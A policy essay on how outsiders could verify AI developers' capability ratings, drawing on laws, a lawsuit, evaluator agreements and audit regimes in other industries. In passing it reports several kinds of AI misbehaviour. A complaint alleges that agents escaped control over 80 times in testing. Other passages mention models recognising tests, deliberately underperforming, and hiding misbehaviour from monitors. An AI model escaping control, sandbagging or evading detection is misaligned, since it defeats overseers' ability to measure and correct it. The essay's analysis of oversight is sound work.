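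Developers can hold certificates for things other than their ratings. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that an accredited auditor had certified its management of AI under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. Such an auditor checks whether a company has procedures for handling the risks of its AI systems, but a company with excellent procedures could still get a model's rating badly wrong.

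Evaluations, reviews, audits and certifications address different questions, though people often use the terms interchangeably. For instance, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's model tests separately from its reviews of developers' risk assessments.

| Activity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What can the model do under these conditions? | AISI's runs of Astra in its simulated company |
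| Reviewing a report | Does the company's evidence support its conclusion? | METR's reviews of risk assessments |
| Auditing compliance | Did the company follow its own policy? | Yearly audits under an Illinois law, from 2028 |
| Certifying a rating | Does the rating meet a standard that the company didn't write? | None known |

A wrong rating can pass a repeat test, a review and an audit, but not certification. Suppose a developer rates a model Critical if it scores at least 60% on a biology test, but a model that scores 45% could already help an expert make a new weapon. The developer's model scores 50%, so the developer rates it below Critical. A tester repeats the test and gets the same score. A reviewer agrees that 50% is below the threshold. An auditor confirms that the right committee met and followed the policy. They have all done their jobs, but the rating is still wrong because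 nobody had to check whether 60% was the right threshold.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to involve any. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the change and the reason for it within 30 days.

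*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the thinking behind the law. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so California trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies power to check their claims. The hope is that this will produce the evidence later laws need.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks or about a company's compliance with its framework. A company that rated a model below a threshold while its staff knew otherwise would probably break this rule. But the rule exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that tested carefully and still got the rating wrong would therefore not break the rule, though one that sincerely believed the result of a careless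 test might. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

Outsiders would struggle to learn that a rating was false, so the law's protection for employees may matter more than the fine. The law bars developers from punishing staff who work on safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the public.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state tells developers where to set a capability threshold.

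Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring yearly audits from 2028. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in autumn 2026 that no law yet required developers to undergo outside evaluation, and the Illinois audits will only partly change that. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework will find broken commitments but could leave a badly chosen threshold unchallenged.

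California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. That defence might have persuaded developers to seek certification, but it would also have given them a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would have published a list of them and taken complaints about misconduct.

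The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these laws that lets a regulator test the model. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods and reduce serious risks, regardless of what their own frameworks require. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, gain access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it misleading information. The Act doesn't define the ratings High or Critical, so the Commission could find that a developer had assessed its model badly without saying what the rating should have been.

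The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and carries no penalty. In it, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator of their choosing, who would assess their safety practices.

Stelling and colleagues observe that legislators increasingly treat companies' frameworks as a way for outsiders to hold the companies to account. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less.

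### How much the fines would hurt

The condition given earlier for believing a high rating includes L, the loss a developer expects if it hides a dangerous capability. Fines add to L, but so far very little. At its second-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic takes in about $88,000 a minute, so California's largest fine for one violation would equal 11 minutes of sales, and New York's largest about 34 minutes.

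The European fine is much larger. At the same rate of sales, 3% of a year's revenue is about $1.4 billion. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that honestly declaring a model dangerous would delay its sale by two months and cost the company just under $400 million. The expected fine would exceed that loss only if the company thought its chance of being caught was above about 28%. In practice the chance would have to be higher, because the Act bases the fine on the previous year's turnover, and Anthropic's was much smaller.

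Fines are only part of L, since a developer caught lying would also lose customers, staff and goodwill in government. But fines are the part legislators control directly, and US fines are too small to change the decision of a company this size.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He brought the case under two general laws, the state's ban on unfair competition and its public nuisance law, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports.

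The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, then removed safeguards during tests and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

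OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major developer has found, and that OpenAI has made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with it. No court has tested the allegations yet.

The opening statement of the case is about safeguards and monitoring, not about whether OpenAI gave any model the wrong capability rating. It relies on the claim that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous". A developer's own high rating would be useful evidence that it knew of the danger. A company's lawyers might therefore see some advantage in a vaguer rating or fewer tests, although a developer that chose not to test for dangers would give up its best defence against the charge of carelessness.

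The suit could cost OpenAI more than any fine under SB 53. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's business and make it surrender profits from the practices he objects to. California's unfair competition law also allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have some freedom in how they count them. If a judge counted one violation for each of a million customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

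Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If that is accurate, even a state attorney general has had trouble learning what happened inside the company, and an outsider who doubts a rating would have far less leverage.

### Could investors sue?

American securities law already covers some ratings. Its general anti-fraud rule applies to private share sales as well as public ones, so delaying its listing doesn't exempt OpenAI. Under that rule, investors have to prove that the company lied or was reckless about something that mattered to the price. They generally don't have to prove intent if the false statement is in the documents of a public offering, such as the prospectus, but a system card published elsewhere isn't part of those documents.

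A rating is also partly an opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in an offering document isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company doesn't hold it, or omits facts about its basis that investors would expect to know. So a company that wrote "we believe our model is below the Critical threshold" might not be liable for an honest mistake, but might be liable if it had run only one weak test and didn't disclose that.

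If shares worth $500 billion fell by 4% when a hidden capability came to light, shareholders would lose $20 billion and could sue, though they would probably recover only part of it. Investors could also sue over an exaggerated rating if they had paid more for their shares because it made the technology look more advanced. Securities law thus discourages developers from both understating and exaggerating their models' capabilities, but it would not compensate the victims of an attack.

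### What testers depend on

These laws rarely require an outside examination of a model, so the checking falls to outside testers, who negotiate their terms with the developer. OpenAI describes outside tests as a supplement to its own evaluations under the Preparedness Framework. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, takes a similar view and recommends outside assessments "where appropriate".

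The clearest sign that developers have more power than outside testers is how little time the testers get. SecureBio agreed on five business days to test Astra's biology capabilities before release, cut back its plans, and got only four. The voluntary standard AEF-1, which several testing organisations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks testers are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

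An evaluator can have conflicts of interest even if AI companies don't pay it. METR takes no payment from them for its evaluations, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing power. It acknowledges that this and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR also shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with other employees of these companies. It has disclosed all this and recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

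In mid-September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would carry out its first embedded evaluation, in which the evaluators work inside the company. Accenture's staff would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to sell its AI tools to businesses. The companies didn't mention this possible conflict of interest in their press releases.

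Some overlap is hard to avoid, because only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British assurance firm Adelard, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise has probably encountered the people being examined. For example, the Carnegie report on SB 53 had one writer who has since joined Anthropic, another who has since joined the California emergency agency that receives incident reports under the law, and one adviser who now works at OpenAI.

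A developer that picks its testers could also hire several and publish only the most favorable report. If five competent, honest testers each had an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability, the chance that at least one would miss it is 67%. Readers would then usually see a clean result for a dangerous model.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations and set out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, depending on what each investigation needs.

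| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may withhold material and chooses which staff they meet |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | "Agreed" access, narrower than METR had proposed |
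| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and fix faults | "Deep access"; it mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers but will publish findings |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the teams' members and makes the final decision on much of what they may investigate. The magazine isn't a neutral critic, since its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the restrictions it lists come largely from OpenAI's and the assessors' announcements. METR had written in October that investigators should ideally have access comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without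 being forced to, but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

The most useful term may be OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo Research explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Outsiders normally can't tell what an AI developer has kept back, so they can't assume the worst as Grossman's apple buyers do. If Apollo can report that it asked for certain records and didn't get them, outsiders will at least know those records are missing, though not whether OpenAI withheld them to protect a trade secret or to hide a problem.

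None of these agreements is meant to check a capability rating. The assessors will study how OpenAI's models behave and how the company trains and monitors them. By the summer of 2027 the public may know much more about whether those models conceal misbehaviour, but nothing new about whether Astra can break into "many" hardened systems. Apollo's work could help indirectly. OpenAI has admitted that it would probably fail to notice if a model deliberately underperformed, so evidence that its models don't subvert tests would make its low ratings a little easier to believe.

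### Does anyone have to act on the results?

A tester who finds a serious problem usually can't make the developer fix it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. It extracted 1,120 findings and, using the companies' own frameworks as a guide, judged that 211 described a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer.

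Of the 179 findings that met the criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response on the public record. A response counted only if the company documented a concrete step, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly credited the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 hazards in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

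The true rate of response to the warnings is probably higher than 14%, perhaps much higher. A developer may fix a flaw without announcing it, to avoid alerting attackers, or may not acknowledge a warning because it already knew about the problem. Some findings may have concerned models that the company was about to replace. The study therefore can't show that companies ignored the other 86% of the warnings.

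Outsiders must judge a rating from the public record. If a tester reported that a rating was too low, and the developer neither changed it nor explained why, readers couldn't tell whether the developer had considered the finding and disagreed or had neglected it. A rule requiring developers to answer serious findings in public, with a delay for anything dangerous, would take them little effort and would often let readers tell which had happened. The Belfer researchers also recommend formal arrangements for access, response and follow-up.

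### A plan for audits

Brundage and colleagues propose replacing these private agreements with regular audits. An auditor would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and would judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including models that only employees use.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

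- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more confidential information and a view of the company as a whole, with less reliance on what the company says. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
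- AAL-3 takes still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at this level.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It too is beyond current methods.

On this scale, OpenAI's November agreements seem to go beyond AAL-1 in the material assessors can see, but each covers too little of the company to reach AAL-2.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry, to protect their independence. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a non-profit body would supervise auditors and be able to withdraw their accreditation. The proposal also calls for new ways of paying for audits, so that auditors depend less on the companies they examine. An audit's conclusions would lapse once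 the assumptions behind them no longer held, which could happen when a developer released a new model.

I think the best argument for auditing capability ratings is that many of the open questions about Astra are matters of fact. OpenAI described two successful attacks by Astra on hardened products, and it knows how many such products it had Astra attack. It also knows whether it set its new biology thresholds before or after seeing the scores, and what score on its 41 research bugs would have counted as High. An auditor with the relevant records could probably answer these questions in a few days and publish the answers without naming a vulnerable product. The answers could considerably change an outsider's view of the ratings.

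Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that an evaluator can spend months inside a company and learn little if nobody has decided what to look for or what result would count against the company. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the researchers faced so much material during their six days on site that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones.

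Supporters of audits propose standard procedures and auditors who choose their own measures, which should make it harder for a company to show auditors only what it wants them to see. Some questions also can't be answered without access to the company's systems. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR pointed out that if a later model misbehaved less, it might have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think testers could distinguish these with an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's systems.

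Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify and that publishing more evidence should come first, an objection that is harder to answer. An auditor who certified a vague claim would lend it authority without making it clearer. Cotra also expects published evidence to help companies copy each other's methods and to bring in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from rapid progress than the companies' employees would. If the evidence were public, a company would also gain less by hiring a friendly evaluator.

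Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't be enough, because some details have to stay secret. An auditor could examine a working browser attack in private, and OpenAI could publish how many targets it tried, how long each attempt took and how often people intervened.

Cotra is also writing about the risk that people lose control of AI, where people disagree even about what to measure. Claims about hacking are easier to make precise. An auditor could start checking statements now such as "The model broke into 5 of 20 named products within 48 hours, without human help." But "The model has not reached High in AI self-improvement" depends on how much a mid-career engineer contributes to research, so an auditor verifying it today would mostly add a second opinion to the developer's.

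## How do other industries treat a maker's report on its own product?

Makers mostly publish favourable claims about their own products, such as that a refrigerator saves electricity or an engine meets the pollution limit. A high dangerous-capability rating is unusual because the developer reports that its product could do great harm. Other industries usually act immediately on a maker's report that its product is dangerous, but check a report that it is safe.

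In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect has five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car safety regulator. It must then write to the owners and repair the cars for free. The agency doesn't first ask for proof that the defect is real. Makers recalled more than 29 million vehicles in 2025, according to NHTSA (2026). Some acted under pressure, and NHTSA separately counts the recalls it influenced.

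People act on a car recall partly because they believe it and partly because a false alarm takes only an afternoon of the owner's time. The public can likewise take precautions in response to OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra without first settling how many hardened systems count as "many". Unlike a recall notice, however, a Critical rating may well attract customers and investors.

A rating on a scale can be both an admission of danger and a claim of safety. When OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, it admitted that the model was dangerous but also claimed that it was not Critical. The second claim needs as much checking as any other favourable report.

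How much checking makers' claims get, and from whom, varies a lot:

| Product | Who sets the standard | Who measures | Who pays for the measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cars in the US | NHTSA | The maker, then NHTSA for a sample of models | The maker, and taxpayers for NHTSA's tests |
| Volkswagen's diesel cars | US and Californian regulators | Volkswagen in the laboratory, later a university on the road | Volkswagen, and a non-profit for the road tests |
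| Boeing 737 MAX | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Boeing, whose own staff gave many approvals on the FAA's behalf | Boeing |
| Energy Star appliances | Two US government agencies | The maker for most products until 2011, then recognised laboratories and outside certifiers | The maker |
| Bonds | Each credit rating agency | The agency | The organisation selling the bond |
| Flaws in software | An international association of security teams | The software's maker, and often a US government database | The maker, and taxpayers for the database |

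### Cars: certify first, test later

US carmakers get about as much trust as AI developers do. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025), the maker itself certifies that a vehicle meets every safety standard, and must use "reasonable care" in doing so. No US official certifies that the car is safe before it goes on sale.

The standards make this trust workable. The law requires NHTSA to write them in objective terms, and the agency publishes the conditions and procedures for each test. According to NHTSA (2020), these govern the agency's own compliance testing. A maker can use other means, such as computer simulation, to satisfy itself that a car complies, but it knows exactly which test the car will face if the agency picks it. NHTSA's compliance office chooses some vehicles at random (NHTSA, *OVSC Mission*).

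Fines on carmakers are capped, so the amount per car can be small when many cars break a rule. A maker can owe up to $27,874 for each car, but no more than $139,356,994 for a related series of violations, according to eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. A maker reaches that ceiling at 5,000 cars. If it had sold 500,000 such cars, the largest fine would come to $279 a car.

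The recall may cost more. At $400 a car, free repairs for those 500,000 cars would cost $200 million, and the maker would owe that even for an honest mistake. A maker that certifies its own cars therefore pays much of the cost of getting it wrong. An AI developer that rates a model too low in good faith faces no similar cost unless the model causes harm and somebody sues.

If carmakers worked as AI developers do, each would write its own braking standard, and one might promise only that its cars stop within a "reasonable" distance. No amount of testing would let NHTSA show that this maker's certification was wrong.

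### Volkswagen: a car that recognised the test

American regulators set a public limit for nitrogen oxides, harmful gases in diesel exhaust, and approved models largely on the results of makers' own laboratory tests, which Volkswagen's cars passed.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road with portable instruments. It hoped to show European regulators how clean diesels sold in America were. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed the researchers' bench tests in California.

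Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but the update changed little. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its models for the next year. Its software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel to detect when a car was on a test bench, and ran the full pollution controls only then. Volkswagen had sold about half a million such cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide. It later pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American penalties, on top of a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, mostly for buying back cars.

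Repeating the official test would have confirmed Volkswagen's results. Engineers uncovered the cheating because they ran a different test that was closer to how people use cars.

AI models can recognise tests too, and OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that cheated, but a model could learn to hold back during tests without anyone at the developer intending it. Investigators might then find no incriminating emails or code. An outsider would be more likely to catch this by watching the model in ordinary work than by rerunning the developer's tests.

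### Boeing: a hazard rating that was too low

The FAA sets the safety rules for aircraft but lets employees whom Boeing pays and manages approve much of the company's design work on the FAA's behalf. There is a serious case for this arrangement, since Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best and flying became far safer over the decades in which the FAA delegated such work. The agency's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all of this work in-house would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

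Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with a system called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing had to rate the severity of an MCAS failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. It rated a failure in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Because of that rating, Boeing did not have to do a more detailed analysis. The final design relied on a single sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the oncoming air.

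Of the six cases, this is the closest parallel to a capability rating, because the company that rated the danger would also have had to pay for the extra precautions.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to such a failure in a simulator and described the outcome as catastrophic. A House committee found that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency. Boeing later made MCAS about four times as powerful, and the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that key FAA engineers were unaware of the change. The committee also obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

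Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a sensor gave false readings and MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Regulators grounded the fleet, for 20 months in the United States, and Boeing lost more than $20 billion.

Boeing therefore should have expected an enormous loss, L, if it hid a danger, and it still rated the system too low. The earlier condition for believing a rating multiplies L by *p*, the company's own estimate of the chance that the danger is real. If Boeing's engineers thought that chance was one in 10,000, a loss of $20 billion would have counted as much in their decision as a certain loss of $2 million. Bigger penalties make a company more honest about dangers it believes in, but they do less to correct a company that is wrongly confident, which is a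 reason for someone outside the company to estimate the chance too.

### Energy Star: from self-certification to outside tests

Energy Star is an American label for appliances that use little energy. In 2009 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented four manufacturers and applied for the label for 20 products that didn't exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 of them received the label. One was a petrol-powered alarm clock about the size of a small generator. Another was a room air cleaner, although the picture on its maker's website showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it.

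The programme required a check by an independent third party for only four of the 20 products, and those four are the most informative:

| What the programme required | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's word only (16 products) | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| An independent check (4 products) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The requirement for an independent check made a difference only when officials consulted the outside body. They looked for a fan in that body's register and rejected it because it wasn't there. The air cleaner also needed confirmation from an outside laboratory, but the investigators left the file number blank, and officials accepted their emailed promise that it met the standard.

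Energy Star officials told GAO that they also relied on tests of products already on sale, and on manufacturers to test competitors' appliances and report cheating. GAO didn't evaluate those controls, so its experiment shows how easily a fraudulent product could get the label but doesn't measure how many real products had it wrongly. Complaints from competitors had led to action over some LG refrigerators. AI developers could similarly check one another by buying access to rivals' released models, but they would be testing versions with the safeguards on.

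The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which now runs product labelling, changed the rules soon afterwards. According to EPA slides, from 1 January 2011 a new product had to pass a test in a recognised laboratory, and an outside body had to certify it. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products* reports that makers could still use their own laboratories if staff from a certification body witnessed or supervised the test. That exception could suit AI, because an outsider who watched OpenAI's staff attack a browser with Astra could confirm how many targets they tried without holding a copy of the model.

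ENERGY STAR certifiers now retest products already on the market. In many categories, they must test at least 10% of models each year. EPA may choose up to half of those, and the rest are drawn at random (EPA, *2024 ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category*, 2023). EPA's *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products* (2024) reports that certifiers tested 1,218 models in 2023 and EPA disqualified 74, for a compliance rate of 94%.

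The 94% is only a rough guide. Some of the 74 had failed in an earlier year, and if EPA picks models for testing because it suspects them, the true rate across all products could be higher. No comparable figure exists from before 2011, so the tests can't show how much the switch improved honesty. The tests do help EPA find problems, such as the unusually high failure rate among light bulbs, and the agency put the worst manufacturers under closer supervision.

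### Software makers rate their own flaws

Software companies routinely disclose dangerous flaws in their products and publish a severity score for each, using a public formula called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, and the formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. A score of 7.0 to 8.9 is called High, and 9.0 or more is Critical.

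Under version 3.1 of the formula, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take complete control of a program, without an account or any action by the victim, scores 9.8, which is rated "Critical". If the attacker needs an ordinary user's account, the score is 8.8, so a company can avoid the "Critical" rating by changing only its answer about whether an account is needed.

The US government's National Vulnerability Database has long published its own severity scores for software flaws. In 2023 the security company VulnCheck looked at about 25,000 flaws that also had a second score, typically from the software's maker. The two scores differed for about 14,000 of them, or 56%.

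Some of these disagreements come from outsiders' mistakes or inconsistent scoring, rather than from makers playing down their flaws. In 2023 the database gave a score of 9.8 to a fault in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's developers, who knew more about the fault, protested that it was an ordinary bug with no effect on security, and the database cut the score to 3.3. Scores can also change when the same person repeats the exercise. When researchers asked 59 users of the formula to score the same flaws a second time, 68% of them gave different severity ratings.

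A public formula has made disagreements easy to examine, though it hasn't ended them. The scorer publishes every answer along with the total, so a reader can see that the maker thinks an attacker needs an account while the database's scorers think otherwise, and check who is right. OpenAI's and Irregular's findings on Astra would be much easier to reconcile if both had stated, for every target, which protections were on, how long the model worked and whether anyone helped it.

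### Credit ratings: outsiders who need the maker's business

When a company or bank sells bonds, a rating agency, rather than the seller, rates them on the agency's own scale. But the seller usually chooses and pays the agency, so an agency with a reputation for strictness may lose customers.

The official commission on the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and eventually downgraded 83% of them. The rating agencies had other problems, including models that assumed house prices wouldn't fall across the whole country at once, so these failures don't prove that issuers' fees corrupted the ratings.

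*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) mentions two studies that come closer to isolating the effect of the fees. One found that, within a single credit rating agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that handled the business of issuing ratings. The other compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose from them.

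Congress tightened the rules for credit rating agencies after the 2008 financial crisis, but a bond's seller still normally picks and pays the agency that rates it. In 2010 Congress considered having a public board assign agencies to certain securities, but ordered a study of the idea instead. An AI developer that hires its own testers is in the same position as the bond seller. Most AI testers take less money from developers than rating agencies take from their customers, but they depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

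### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when a company no longer chooses its own auditor. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visit three times a year, for about a day each time, and measure the factory's air and water pollution.

Factories hired and paid their auditors. The rules included sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications, had to renew their licences every two years and couldn't audit the same factory for more than three consecutive years. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 for an audit, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

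The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 under the old rules and put 233, chosen at random, under new ones:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to do the work properly.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
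- In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched these rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also had the colleges recheck some plants that were still under the old rules, which let them compare reported pollution with real pollution in both groups.

Under the old rules, the auditors' reports were largely false. They reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the rechecks found 59% above it. The auditors also tended to report readings just within the limit, which were unlikely to attract attention.

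| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often auditors than rechecks found a reading within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The researchers could rule out better auditors joining the scheme as the cause, because some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and those firms reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen them.

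About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread around their average). Most of the reduction came from cleaner waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to be sure of. The share of readings within the limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

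The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because the plants that produced them had bad records.

The experiment also can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. In a separate part of the study, the researchers arranged for some plants to have about four official inspections a year instead of two. Inspectors found more violations, but the plants didn't significantly reduce their pollution, according to preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013).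 Duflo and colleagues think this was because there were still several steps between an inspection and any penalty.

Readings bunched just below the limit might reveal a dishonest AI developer, as they did the auditors in Gujarat. Astra came within 25% of the threshold on only one of the three tests for a Critical rating in biology where a higher score is better, so its scores show no obvious bunching. But this is less reassuring than it would be in Gujarat. The auditors there had to fake readings because they couldn't move the legal limit, whereas a developer that sets its own thresholds could report every score honestly and put the thresholds wherever it liked.

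### What makes a maker's report usable

Four conditions recur in the cases where outsiders could rely on a maker's report, and at least one was missing where they couldn't:

| Condition | In other industries | AI capability ratings in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A public standard that the maker didn't write | US car standards must be objective, with published test procedures | Each developer writes its own thresholds |
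| Spot checks by outsiders | Gujarat's rechecks covered 20% of readings; Energy Star retests at least 10% of models in many categories | Outsiders test some leading models, usually by agreement with the developer; none tests a random sample |
| Penalties for a wrong report | Free repairs for cars, billions of dollars for Volkswagen, disconnected electricity for some plants in Gujarat | Small fines in California, larger ones in the European Union, lawsuits after an accident |
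| Checkers whom the maker doesn't choose | Random assignment in Gujarat, NHTSA's own tests | Developers choose most testers, though government institutes such as AISI decide for themselves what to examine |

These conditions depend on one another. Duflo and colleagues point out that rechecks alone would give auditors little reason to be honest if plants could still hire lenient ones. Randomly assigning auditors would also fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. For AI, this suggests that more testing under the present terms may achieve less than its supporters hope, as extra inspections did in Gujarat.

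The public standard probably has to come first. Without one, a spot check can't show that a rating is wrong. Irregular didn't see Astra break any "fully hardened" target, but OpenAI's Critical rating stood because nobody had defined "hardened". The Boeing and Volkswagen cases show that a public standard isn't enough either, since both companies worked under detailed ones.

A central fund would be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's sales, at their rate in the second quarter of 2026, would raise about $46 million a year. AISI puts the cost of a typical run of Astra through its simulated company at $429, so running models would use a small part of the fund, and most of it could pay for skilled people.

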